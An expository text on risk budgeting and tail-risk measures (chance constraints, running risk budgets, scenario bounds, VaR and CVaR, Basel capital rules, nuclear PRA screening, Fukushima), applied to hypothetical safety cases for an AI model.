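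The algorithm starts by giving each step an equal share of the risk limit and plans the best path under those shares. At many steps the path stays well clear of its safety margin, so the true risk there is lower than the share. The algorithm takes back some of this unused risk, divides it among the steps where the path is right at its margin, and plans again. Each new path is at least as good as the last, although the 2008 version isn't guaranteed to find the best allocation.

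Ono and Williams tested risk allocation in a simulation of the submarine, using real depth data from Monterey Bay. The submarine had to stay as close to the seafloor as possible with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. Risk allocation reduced the submarine's average height above the seafloor by 44% compared with an older, very cautious method. The chance of a collision rose from below 1 in 100,000 to 3.7%, still within the limit.

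The 2014 paper compares optimised shares with equal shares more directly, using 100 simulated trials with a randomly placed obstacle and a risk limit of 1%. With equal shares, the vehicle hit the obstacle 0.022% of the time and the average control effort was 0.726. Optimising the shares reduced the average control effort by 8%, to 0.666, but made collisions 44 times as frequent, at 0.96%.

Both plans stay within the limit, so the optimised plan is better by the paper's criteria. But the plan with equal shares left 98% of the permitted risk unused, and that margin could have absorbed some error in the model of the disturbances. The optimised plan has almost no margin. An operator who optimises the shares should expect to use the whole limit, and should choose the limit accordingly.

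More recent work lets the shares change during the journey. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, point out that fixed shares stay the same whether an obstacle is near or far. Their controller sets new shares each time it plans. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, apply the idea to one spacecraft approaching another, with a separate share for each constraint at each time step.

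The assistant's operator could divide its risk limit among kinds of failure. Suppose there are two kinds, dangerous medical advice and help with weapons, and the limit is 0.1 expected failures a year in total. Holding medical failures to r₁ a year costs 0.9/r₁ million dollars, and holding weapons failures to r₂ a year costs 0.1/r₂ million. Equal shares of 0.05 cost $18 million and $2 million, or $20 million in total. The cheapest division gives 0.075 to medical advice and 0.025 to weapons. It costs $12 million and $4 million, or $16 million in total, which saves the operator $4 million a year.

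This calculation treats every failure as equally bad, which is hard to defend when one of them involves weapons. It also ignores who bears the risk. The racing driver who takes a risk at the corner also gains the time it saves, but the assistant's operator would save money by giving the largest shares of the risk to the users who cost the most to protect, perhaps people in a mental health crisis. An operator that allocates risk this way therefore also needs to limit the risk to any one person, as launch regulators do.

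### A fresh allowance for every plan

Most controllers plan some distance ahead, carry out the first step, observe what happened and plan again. This helps them cope better with surprises, but it creates a problem for the risk limit. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem for self-driving vehicles.

Suppose a mission has 1,000 steps and a risk limit of 1%, and its controller plans 20 steps ahead. A proportionate allowance for each plan is 0.01 × 20/1,000 = 0.0002, which averages 10⁻⁵ per step. But a planner that allocates risk freely may put the whole 0.0002 on the first step and none on the other 19. The controller carries out the first step, discards the other 19 and makes a new plan with a new allowance of 0.0002. Over 1,000 steps the total can reach 0.2, twenty times the limit, even though every plan stayed within its allowance. In general,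 the total can exceed the limit by a factor equal to the number of steps in each plan.

Huang and colleagues solve this with a running risk budget. After each step, the controller subtracts the risk that the step carried, whether or not anything went wrong. It may take an action only if the remaining budget covers both the action and an emergency stop afterwards. When no plan fits within the budget, the vehicle stops. The team tested the method in two driving simulations and demonstrated it on a full-size truck. Under the guarantee, a stationary vehicle counts as safe, even if someone else drives into it.

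A controller that resets its risk allowance partway through a mission can exceed the limit for the whole mission, even if nothing has gone wrong so far. Suppose the limit is 1%, and a plan carries a 0.6% risk in the first half and 0.4% in the second. After a safe first half, the remaining risk under that plan is about 0.4%. If the controller resets its allowance to 1% and uses all of it, the risk for the whole mission, judged from the start, is about 1.6%.

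*PRO-SPECT* (Fowler, Er and colleagues, April 2026) seems to make this mistake. It presents a planner for a drone that recharges on a ground vehicle between flights, with one failure limit for the whole mission. When the planner revises its route, it recalculates the allowed risk by deducting the risk of flights beyond the new plan, but not the risk of flights already made. Suppose a mission has ten flights with a 0.1% risk each and a limit of 1%. Before the tenth flight, the formula allows a risk of 1% for that flight alone, which would bring the mission's total to about 1.9%. The paper states that its bound holds whenever replanning occurs, but the formula limits only the risk still to come.

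A company that releases a new model every month can exceed its limit in the same way. Suppose the limit is 0.1 expected severe failures a year, and each release has a safety case showing that it would meet this limit over a full year. Of the 0.1 failures, 0.08 are expected in the first month, before users have exposed the model's worst faults, and 0.02 in the other eleven. If the company replaces each model after one month, it should expect 12 × 0.08 = 0.96 severe failures a year, almost ten times its limit, even if all twelve safety cases are correct.

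The operator could remedy this with a single running risk budget for the year, subtracting each release's estimated risk for as long as the release is in use and holding back any release whose estimated risk exceeds what remains. It should also keep a reserve for withdrawing a faulty model, because harm can continue while staff find the fault, and withdrawal doesn't undo answers people already have. The method works only if the risk estimates are sound. A year without incidents doesn't justify adding to the budget, especially when the expected number of incidents was 0.1.

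Wang and Gros propose a different rule: the new plan's chance of finishing safely from the vehicle's current state must be at least a set fraction of the old plan's. In their example, the first plan is at least 98% safe, and each of ten revisions must keep at least 99% of the previous plan's chance of success. This guarantees a mission success rate of 0.98 × 0.99¹⁰, or 88.6%. The ten 1% concessions account for most of the permitted 11.4% risk of failure. Small concessions also compound when companies judge each model against its predecessor. If each release may be 10% more dangerous than the last, the twelfth revision can be more than three times as dangerous as the original.

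### Planning against samples

The methods described so far require a formula for the risk of each step. When there isn't one, engineers can use the scenario approach. The planner draws N disturbances from a simulator or from records, then searches for the plan that best meets its objective while staying safe under all of them. In Wang and Gros's version, each sample is a complete sequence of disturbances for the rest of the mission, so the method handles the joint constraint directly, without dividing the risk limit among steps.

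The question is how many samples are enough. Wang and Gros use the bound

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d).

Here ε is the highest acceptable chance that the finished plan fails under a new disturbance. The doubt δ, which control engineers usually write as β, is the chance that an unlucky sample produced a plan with a failure rate above ε. The number d counts the quantities the planner can adjust. It appears because the planner designed the plan around these samples, so passing them is weaker evidence than passing a fresh test. A planner with more quantities to adjust can fit its samples more closely, so it needs more of them.

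With d = 10, the bound gives:

| Failure rate ε | Doubt δ | Confidence | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10⁻³ | 99.9% | 3,382 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 99.9999% | 4,764 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 99.9999% | 47,632 |
| 0.00001 | 10⁻⁶ | 99.9999% | 4.8 million |

Making the doubt δ a thousand times smaller requires only 41% more samples, because the number of samples depends on the logarithm of δ. But it takes ten times as many samples to make the failure rate ten times smaller.

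A developer can therefore advertise 99.9999% confidence in a poor result. If the assistant's operator were 99.9999% confident that at most 1% of answers were severe failures, the bound would still allow 10 million severe failures a day. Readers of a safety case should look for ε first. Like a confidence percentage in a test report, this δ covers only the chance that the random sample was unrepresentative.

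To reach the assistant's threshold of 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ with d = 10 and the same confidence, the operator would need about 170 trillion samples, as many as the queries the assistant answers in 476 years. The number would be far larger for a language model, which has billions of adjustable parameters. The bound also applies only to convex problems, in which the average of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. A single obstacle is enough to break this condition, because averaging a path to its left with a path to its right gives a path that hits it. Nothing suggests that training a language model meets this condition.

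When its conditions hold, the bound tends to require more samples than necessary. In a simulation of 100,000 missions, Wang and Gros found a success rate of 99.88%, although they had required only 88.63%. Using too few samples is worse. The 2014 comparison of planners also included a method that optimises against 100 samples and has no such guarantee. With a risk limit of 1%, its plans failed 12.4% of the time. They also had the lowest cost of any method tested, because the optimiser chose routes that were safe in the 100 samples but dangerous in other cases. A developer who trains a model on a fixed set of attacks and then reports its success against the same set risks the same error.

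### Where AI systems differ

Boole's inequality and the running budget apply to any system, because they rely only on adding probabilities. It is harder to show that each part stays within its share. Control engineers can do this because they know a lot about the vehicle and its surroundings, but AI developers lack most of the equivalent knowledge.

These planners describe an aircraft's state with a few numbers, and an equation predicts the next state from the current one, the controls and a random disturbance, so the planner can measure how far the aircraft is from the storm. A language model has no agreed equivalent. Its state might be the text of the conversation, the billions of values inside the network, or some summary of them, and nobody has defined the boundary of the safe region for any of these. Liu and colleagues try to simplify the state by grouping similar conversations into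 modes, but their bounds are still far too weak for a system of this size. Without a distance to the boundary, an operator can't calculate a margin and may not notice a near miss.

The assistant's disturbances are also much harder to describe. They are its users' queries, which change with the news, with new products built on the model and with what people learn it can do. Geng and Xie note that most results in the field assume that the disturbances follow a fixed distribution, even if the planner doesn't know it. Many methods assume more. Ono and his co-authors need Gaussian noise of known size, and Huang's team relies on previously checked models of other drivers' behaviour. Engineers can also use a stricter constraint that must hold for every distribution in a chosen set, but the operator would have to choose a set wide enough to include the distribution of next year's queries.

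Attackers cause a deeper problem, because they choose the disturbance. A person trying to misuse the assistant looks for prompts that make it fail, whereas gusts of wind don't become more frequent where an aircraft is weakest. The risk therefore can't be estimated from how rare those prompts are in ordinary traffic.

Control engineers can plan for the worst case instead, but only when they can bound the size of a disturbance. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg describe such plans as often too conservative, even for vehicles. For an assistant, some possible prompt will almost certainly cause a failure, so a useful guarantee has to assume limits on what an attacker can do, as Liu and colleagues' guarantee does.

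The operator can still give deliberate misuse its own share of the yearly limit, but it has to base that share on how many people try and how likely they are to succeed, not on how rare their prompts are. If 1,000 people a year make a serious attempt and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a severe failure, they account for 0.01 expected failures a year, a tenth of the operator's limit.

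## Limiting how bad the excluded cases can be

A chance constraint limits the probability that an aircraft enters a storm, but not how much damage the storm does. Suppose a passenger accepts a 1% chance of entering the storm, and two routes each carry exactly that risk. On the first, a gust would push the aircraft into the storm's edge and cause $20,000 of damage. On the second, a gust would push it into the centre and destroy it, a loss we value at $10 million. The second route is slightly shorter and saves $50 of fuel.

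A planner that looks for the cheapest route within the constraint picks the second. It saves $50 and raises the expected loss from $200 to $100,000. The software is working correctly. It uses the permitted 1% wherever that saves the most fuel, because the constraint treats all violations alike. A developer who tunes the assistant to please as many users as possible while limiting the number of failures could get a similar result. If users value risky chemistry answers more than risky medical ones, the tuning will use the permitted failures on chemistry.

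### Value at risk and the average beyond it

Finance has a measure that shares this weakness and another that largely corrects it. Let L be the loss and q a level such as 0.99. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that we stay within with probability at least q:

VaR(q) = the smallest number ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ q.

A chance constraint is a limit on VaR. As Geng and Xie point out, requiring P(L ≤ 0) ≥ q is the same as requiring VaR(q) ≤ 0.

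Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which banks call expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 1 − q of cases. Formally, it averages VaR over all levels from q to 1:

CVaR(q) = 1/(1 − q) × ∫ VaR(u) du, for u from q to 1.

Take ten equally likely losses, in millions of dollars: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100. At q = 0.8, VaR is 3, because eight of the ten losses are 3 or less. CVaR is the average of the worst two, (10 + 100)/2 = 55. If the largest loss grows from 100 to 1,000, VaR is still 3 but CVaR rises to 505.

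CVaR can't be lower than VaR at the same level, since it averages VaR at that level and above. Requiring CVaR(q) ≤ c therefore also enforces the chance constraint that the loss exceeds c with probability at most 1 − q. If losses can't be negative, the probability of a loss above any larger amount x is also at most (1 − q)c/x. For example, with q = 0.99 and c = $1 million, a loss above $1 million has at most a 1% chance, and a loss above $100 million at most a 0.01% chance. CVaR(0.99) is $10 million for the route past the storm's centre and $20,000 for the other route, so a limit of $50,000 would rule out the first.

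### Two loans that pass and a pair that fails

A bank makes two independent loans of $1 million. Each has a 4% chance of default, in which case the bank loses the whole amount. The bank requires at least a 95% chance of no loss, and each loan passes on its own. But the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the two loans together fail.

Now suppose both borrowers depend on the same employer, so they default together or not at all. The chance of any loss is back to 4%, so the pair passes, although the bank is now far more likely to lose both loans.

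| | Chance of any loss | VaR(0.95) | CVaR(0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loan | 4% | 0 | $0.8 million |
| Two independent loans | 7.84% | $1 million | $1.03 million |
| Two loans that default together | 4% | 0 | $1.6 million |

The independent pair has the higher VaR of the two but the lower CVaR. The CVaR of a pair is never more than the sum of its members' separate CVaRs, a property called subadditivity.

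The parts of a system can each pass a probability threshold that the whole system fails. If ten products built on the assistant each have an independent 0.8% chance of a serious loss in a year, each passes a 99% test, but the chance that at least one has such a loss is 7.7%. If the operator instead sets a CVaR limit for each team and every team meets it, the CVaR of the whole system can't exceed the sum of those limits, even if one fault affects every product.

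### Coherent measures for robots

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) argue that robots should use measures with this property. They imagine a certification agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs, and ask how a sensible agency would set the deposit.

Majumdar and Pavone's first four rules come from finance, where a risk measure that satisfies them is called coherent. A robot that costs at least as much as another in every outcome needs at least as large a deposit. Adding a guaranteed cost of $100 raises the deposit by $100. Doubling every cost doubles the deposit. Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits. Majumdar and Pavone add that robots whose costs always rise and fall together should get no discount for being combined, and that the deposit should depend only on the possible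 costs and their probabilities.

CVaR satisfies all six rules and VaR fails only subadditivity, but minimising VaR can still lead to absurd choices. In one example, a robot chooses between two plans, each with three possible costs that have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The first plan costs 1, 2 or 3, and the second costs 1, 1.99 or 10 billion. VaR at the 70% level is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR picks the second. Adding the variance to the average cost, a common method in robotics, breaks the first rule. In another example, this method ranks a controller above an alternative that never does worse and sometimes does better.

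The 2024 survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* also describes how coherent measures protect against errors in the probabilities themselves. The survey and Majumdar and Pavone both express such a measure as the worst expected loss over a set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the original probabilities by at most 1/(1 − q), which is 5 at q = 0.8. In the list of ten losses, we can raise the probabilities of the two largest from 10% to 50% each, which makes the expected loss 55, the CVaR. A scenario that the analysts left out adds nothing to the CVaR, because its probability is zero and stays zero when multiplied by 5.

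The deposit makes sense only if every cost has a price in money. Majumdar and Pavone also show that a plan's CVaR can be above the limit at the start even when it is certain to be within the limit after the first step. They recommend applying the measure step by step instead, but concede that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

### Why bank regulators changed their measure

The Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from more than two dozen countries agree on common standards, used to use VaR at 99% to set how much capital banks hold against trading losses. After the 2008 financial crisis, its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) proposed expected shortfall at 97.5% instead. The review criticised VaR for failing to capture tail risk and said the old rules had "incentivised banks to take on tail risk".

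Suppose a trader sells insurance that earns $1 million with probability 99.1% and loses $500 million with probability 0.9%. VaR at 99% is a gain of $1 million, so by that measure the bank needs no capital for the trade. Expected shortfall at 97.5% is a loss of about $179 million.

The Committee lowered the level from 99% to 97.5% because it thought expected shortfall at 97.5% would cover about as much risk as VaR at 99%, with more stable results. For a bell curve, VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall is 2.34. If losses instead have a heavy tail, with P(L > x) = x⁻², VaR is 10 and expected shortfall is about 12.6, so a bank with such losses would need roughly a quarter more capital. The Basel Committee (2016) adopted the change, which takes effect in its consolidated rules from January 1, 2023.

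Critics objected that expected shortfall is harder to estimate and test than VaR. A year has about 250 trading days, so a 97.5% expected shortfall averages only the worst six or so, and one extreme day can dominate the result. A supervisor tests a bank's 99% VaR by counting the days when losses exceeded it, and expects two or three a year. *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (2018) explains that expected shortfall has no equivalent count.

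Forecasts of expected shortfall are also hard to compare, because no scoring rule for expected shortfall alone gives the best average score to whoever forecasts the true value. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give rules that work if the bank also forecasts VaR. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, suggest approximating expected shortfall by VaR at four levels and testing each by counting how often losses exceed it. They still consider expected shortfall a good measure.

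Under the Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), banks calculate capital from expected shortfall, but supervisors still test the models mainly by counting the days when losses exceed the 99% VaR. A model can pass that test and still be badly wrong about how large the worst losses are. For the risk that borrowers default, the Committee kept VaR, at 99.9% over one year, and concedes that no robust direct test of such a figure is possible. Losses should exceed a correct estimate only about once in a thousand years, and the thresholds in AI safety cases are far stricter than that.

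Limits on expected shortfall may also fail to restrain someone who doesn't bear the worst losses. Armstrong (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, studied traders who care little how large a loss becomes once it is very large. In standard market models, limits on VaR or expected shortfall don't reduce what such traders can achieve. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) traces the problem to trades that offer a chance of profit with no measured risk. Because measured risk is proportional to the size of a position, a trader can make such a trade a thousand times larger and its measured risk will still be zero.

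Armstrong found that a limit can restrain these traders if each extra dollar of loss counts for more than the one before. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) shows that limits on VaR or expected shortfall can also work if they are strict enough and the risk manager keeps reapplying them during trading. An AI company is in a similar position to these traders when a failure could cause more damage than the company is worth, because bankruptcy limits what its owners can lose.

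### Controlling the tail of a language model's answers

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to toxic language. The method leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter. An automatic scorer rates each candidate answer, and the system shows only answers that score below a cut-off. The cut-off must keep the toxicity people would find in the worst answers below a target, even if the scorer often disagrees with people.

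The developer collects a sample of prompts, generates several answers to each and has people rate them all. For each possible cut-off, the developer finds the worst human rating among each prompt's passing answers and estimates the CVaR of these worst ratings. The developer then adds a margin for sampling error to each estimate and picks the loosest cut-off that meets the target, as long as every stricter cut-off also meets it. In use, the system generates answers until one passes.

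With probability at least 1 − δ, the CVaR of the human ratings is guaranteed to be no higher than the target. δ covers only the chance of drawing an unlucky sample of prompts. Chen and colleagues promise a finite-sample guarantee in their introduction, but for the main version they prove only that the probability approaches 1 − δ as the sample grows. Two versions that are more cautious do have finite-sample guarantees. All these guarantees assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample.

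In the experiment, Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, wrote 40 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. The team used 60% of the prompts to choose the cut-off and the rest to test it. The targets limited average toxicity over the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of cases to between 0.15 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. All three versions met the targets, and the main version came closest to them, so it needed the fewest draws per answer. Answers also needed fewer draws when the scorer agreed better with the "human" ratings, which in fact came from another automatic scorer, Detoxify.

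This is good evidence that the calibration works for moderately rare outcomes. At the 90% level, 600 of the 6,000 calibration prompts fall in the tail, but only six would at 99.9%. A CVaR of toxicity also doesn't measure how much worse instructions for a weapon are than an insult, because both could score 1.

Users' behaviour changes, and some users are hostile, so the same team has since dropped the assumption of a fixed distribution. The method in Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, adjusts the cut-off after every round. It relies on another formula for CVaR:

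CVaR(q) = the minimum over c of c + E[max(L − c, 0)]/(1 − q).

In the list of ten losses, c = 3 gives 3 + 10.4/0.2 = 55, as before. The formula turns CVaR into an average, which a controller can track round by round. The controller tightens the filter when the quantity inside the minimum is above the target and loosens it when the quantity is below. It also keeps improving its choice of c. For any sequence of prompts, the CVaR of the losses over T rounds exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T.

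The team tested this on Llama 3.2-3B with a CVaR target of 0.1 for the worst 15% of rounds. They used three streams of answers: one steady, one that grew more toxic, and one that grew more toxic and also jumped unpredictably. The controller kept CVaR close to the target in all three. A fixed cut-off, chosen with the 2025 method from the first 1,000 samples, kept CVaR well below the target by rejecting far more answers. Adapting therefore made the model more useful, but the experiment doesn't show that it prevented harm a fixed filter would have let through.

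The guarantee is too weak to help with rare catastrophes. With losses between 0 and 1, the constants in the proof imply that the permitted excess over the target falls below 0.1 only after more than 20,000 rounds. For the worst one in a million rounds, reaching the same level would take about 6 × 10²⁴ rounds, or 17 trillion years of the assistant's traffic. These are worst-case figures, and the controller may do much better in practice. But it also needs a rating of the actual harm after each round, and it tightens the filter only after a loss occurs. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) takes a CVaR limit into account when training the model itself, but its guarantee requires calibration data that resemble future data.

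### What an average over the tail leaves out

CVaR can only account for losses that the analysts include. In the invented case where incidents ten times as deadly are five times as rare, assume that the assistant causes at most one incident a year. VaR at 99% is then 10 deaths a year, and CVaR is 230. If the analysts drop every type of incident with a yearly probability below 1 in 1,000, VaR is still 10 but CVaR falls to 39. Switching to CVaR after making that cut would therefore miss most of the expected deaths in the worst 1% of years. To include them, the operator has to estimate the probability and size of the rarest incidents, for which it has the least data.

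If the tail is heavy enough, CVaR is infinite. For example, if P(L > x) = 1/x for losses above 1, VaR at 99% is 100, but CVaR is infinite at every level. Real losses have an upper limit, so we can cap L to get a finite CVaR, but the result depends on the cap. A cap of one million gives a CVaR at 99% of about 1,020, and a cap of one billion gives about 1,710.

CVaR also doesn't distinguish recoverable harm from irrecoverable harm. Suppose 100 people die in each of the worst 1% of years. CVaR at 99% is 100 deaths, the same as if one million people died in one in 10,000 of those worst years and nobody died in the rest. A society could learn from the first pattern and adjust. A disaster that destroyed the institutions needed to respond might leave no such chance. Putting a higher price on each death would not capture that difference.

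### Limits by severity class

A simpler safeguard is to give each class of severity its own limit. The operator could divide its 0.1 severe failures a year so that each class gets a tenth of the allowance of the class below:

| Deaths per incident | Limit on incidents a year | Incidents a year in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.0009 | 0.0032 |
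| 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.00009 | 0.00064 |
| 10,000 or more | 0.000009 | 0.000128 |

The invented case just meets the total limit of 0.1, but it fails the limit for every class except the first. The class limits also stop an optimiser from reducing the number of small incidents in ways that raise the chance of a huge one. Dividing the limit by ten at each step allows roughly the same expected number of deaths in every class. An operator who considers one disaster with 1,000 deaths worse than 1,000 separate deaths should divide by more than ten.

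Within a class, the limit again doesn't distinguish between bad incidents and much worse ones. This problem is worst in the top class, where severity has no upper bound. Testing also can't confirm a limit of nine incidents in a million years, so the operator would have to argue from how the assistant could cause such an incident and what would stop it.

Where the operator can't make that argument, it can limit the consequence. Under a similar Basel rule, a bank that can't produce an acceptable stress scenario for a risk it can't model must hold capital against the maximum possible loss. An operator could likewise assume the worst that an agent's permissions allow, then reduce the permissions until that outcome is tolerable. An agent that can spend at most $10,000 can't lose $1 million of its user's money through its own payments, however badly its developers have misjudged the probability.

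Such caps work for money, access to machines and other things the operator controls. They work much less well for information, because the operator can't take back an answer or limit what its reader does with it. For the most dangerous information, the only comparable limit is to keep the model from having it or giving it to anyone. The operator also needs an automatic cap on what all the agents together can spend, because one fault could make a million agents each spend their full $10,000, for a loss of $10 billion.

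## Checking what the model of uncertainty leaves out

Chance constraints, CVaR limits and severity classes all work on the scenarios in the analysts' model. Someone has usually already shortened the list of scenarios or cut off a probability distribution at some maximum. Software then often rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one again, and the later calculation doesn't show that anything is missing.

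### Adding the excluded probability back

Let F be the event that a query, a flight or a year of operation ends in failure, and let M be the event that it falls within the model. Every failure happens either inside the model or outside it, so

P(F) = P(F and M) + P(F and not M).

Nobody has analysed the last term. But failing outside the model can't be more probable than being outside it at all, and the probability of that is η. Therefore

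P(F) ≤ P(F and M) + η.

Suppose a proof shows that P(F and M) is at most 10⁻⁹, but one case in 10,000 falls outside the model (η = 10⁻⁴). The overall bound is then 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁴, or about 10⁻⁴, so tightening the proof would hardly lower it.

The bound counts every excluded case as a failure. If only a fraction f of them fail, the second term shrinks to fη, and with f = 1% the overall bound is about 10⁻⁶. To use this smaller bound, an analyst needs evidence about f, which teams rarely collect for cases they have decided not to study. The fraction may well be higher than the failure rate for cases the model covers, because nobody designed the system for the excluded ones.

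### Cutting off the size of a disturbance

A controller that keeps revising its plan needs a plan that meets the safety limit to exist at every step. If gusts can be any size, as a Gaussian distribution implies, a large enough gust could always push a drone so close to a wall that no such plan exists. Engineers often avoid this by assuming that no gust exceeds, say, 10 metres per second. They can then keep the drone far enough from the wall that a safe plan still exists after any gust up to that speed.

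The proof does not apply in a gust of 12 metres per second, and the software may have no plan when the wind is strongest. Engineers who set a maximum gust speed should therefore report the probability of exceeding it, and give the drone a simple fallback such as full thrust away from the wall.

Another common cutoff is three standard deviations. A Gaussian error exceeds that size, in either direction, 0.27% of the time. This may be negligible for a single measurement, but over 1,000 independent steps the chance of at least one larger error is 93%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a cutoff of about 4.4 standard deviations.

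Assuming a Gaussian distribution also leaves out tail probability, even before anyone applies a confidence threshold. Priore and colleagues use Student's t distribution, whose tails get heavier as its "degrees of freedom" decrease and which becomes Gaussian when they are infinite. With three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, errors beyond three standard deviations are five times as common as under the Gaussian. Errors beyond six are about a million times as common (1.9 in 1,000, compared with 2 in a billion). Heavier tails therefore require larger safety margins, as in the earlier example of the drone beside the wall.

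A model that assumes independent errors gives almost no probability to a long run of errors in the same direction, but errors can be related. Priore and colleagues give the example of an aircraft engine whose efficiency changes as its casing warms up, which makes errors early in a flight related to one another. Even the heavy-tailed method leaves out some uncertainty, because it approximates the margins numerically, with an error of unknown size.

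Engineers who sample from past records instead of using a formula still truncate the distribution at the largest value on record. This does limited damage when the tails are light, because a rare disaster then usually comes from many moderately bad values together, and the record contains such values. When the tails are heavy, a rare disaster usually comes from one or two enormous values, which may not be in the record.

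### Dropping accident sequences

A nuclear risk analysis adds up the frequencies of a vast number of accident sequences. Each starts with an event such as a loss of outside power and continues through equipment failures and operator errors. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that the model would be unmanageable if it included every possible starting event and every way a component could fail. Analysts therefore drop, or "screen out", what looks insignificant.

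The cut-off in the guidance depends on which safeguards would still protect the plant after the starting event. Analysts can drop any starting event with a frequency below 10⁻⁸ a year. They can drop one below 10⁻⁷ if its frequency is also less than 1% of the core-damage frequency from the plant's internal events, and the event doesn't damage the core directly or open a path around the containment building. These limits rise to 10⁻⁶ and 10% if core damage would require at least two safety systems to fail independently of the event.

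Each accident sequence that analysts drop should contribute less than 1% of the core-damage frequency for its hazard, and all the dropped sequences together should contribute less than 5%. Six sequences at 0.9% each would meet the individual limit but total 5.4%, so the analysts would have to tighten the individual limit. The limit on the total prevents them from splitting a sequence into pieces small enough to ignore.

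Screening can still go wrong because it relies on the model's own probabilities. An accident sequence might require three operator mistakes, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the mistakes are independent, their combined probability is 10⁻⁹ and the sequence is screened out. But one operator who falls ill during the accident could make all three. Drouin and colleagues therefore recommend a floor of 10⁻⁵ for the combined probability of human errors in a sequence, unless a detailed study of how the errors depend on each other justifies a lower value.

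Analysts also check that the total has converged, by lowering the cut-off tenfold and recalculating until the total barely changes. The American standard for these analyses suggests that a final change of less than 5% is small enough. Suppose the core-damage frequency is 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ a year with a cut-off of 10⁻⁹ a year, 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ with a cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰, and 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ with a cut-off of 10⁻¹¹. The last step adds only 3%, so the analysts can stop.

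Convergence shows that the analysts have dropped little of what was in the model. But a starting event that nobody entered will still be missing, however low they set the cut-off. The frequency can also converge while the expected number of deaths is still rising, as in the invented case where incidents ten times as deadly were only five times as rare.

### The largest credible tsunami

Engineers can also avoid probabilities by designing for a worst case. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "design basis events" as justified worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, that stand in for an endless set of possibilities. If a plant can survive that tsunami, it can survive all the smaller ones. Engineers then don't have to estimate how often each size occurs, but their safety argument depends on what they count as credible.

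The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan was originally designed for a tsunami of about 3 metres, based on the one that reached that coast after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. Its owner, TEPCO, later raised the figure to about 6 metres. In 2008 TEPCO calculated internally that a large earthquake closer to the site could produce a wave of more than 15 metres, but it asked for further study and left the defences as they were. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami of roughly 14 metres flooded buildings that stood 10 metres above the sea. The water disabled most of the backup generators, along with switchboards and batteries, and three reactors melted down.

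The inequality shows why the plant's spare generators reduced the risk so little. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of core damage from internal faults at no more than 10⁻⁶ a year, and a wave that floods all the generators arrives once in 1,000 years. The overall bound is then about 10⁻³ a year, a thousand times the analysed figure, and adding another generator in the same basement would barely lower it.

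Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that accidents such as Fukushima naturally raise questions about whether probabilistic risk assessment is needed or useful. The disaster seems a better reason to widen such analyses than to abandon them. A probabilistic analysis can estimate roughly how often a 15-metre wave will occur, whereas a 6-metre design basis leaves such a wave out entirely.

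Under the guidance from Drouin and colleagues, analysts can't drop a hazard merely because the plant meets its design basis, since a calculation might show that the remaining risk is too large to ignore. They also have to check smaller, more frequent versions of the hazard, because a once-in-a-century flood may be too frequent to drop even if the worst possible flood is rare enough.

For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can easily list enough worst cases to cover the possibilities, because events can vary in so many ways. They also distinguish threats that people know about but dismiss as incredible from threats nobody has thought of. TEPCO's 15-metre wave was the first kind. A reviewer can find such threats by asking what the team considered and rejected.

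### What AI safety cases leave out

Developers often put malicious users outside the scope of a safety case, because they can't say how many people intend harm or what those people will try. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios. Methods for anticipating misuse are also immature, partly because a model's capabilities depend on its prompts, tools and the systems around it.

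Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse the assistant and each sends it 365 queries. Those 365,000 queries are one millionth of the year's traffic, so η = 10⁻⁶. Without evidence about the queries from these people, a safety case that covers only honest users can't support an overall bound below 10⁻⁶, which is far above the assistant's threshold of 2.7 × 10⁻¹³.

A safety analysis can also leave out harms that involve no malice. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the Frontier AI Safety Commitments for focusing on malicious users of hypothetical future systems. They point to other harms, such as unemployment caused by systems that are just good enough, or mistrust caused by large amounts of mediocre information.

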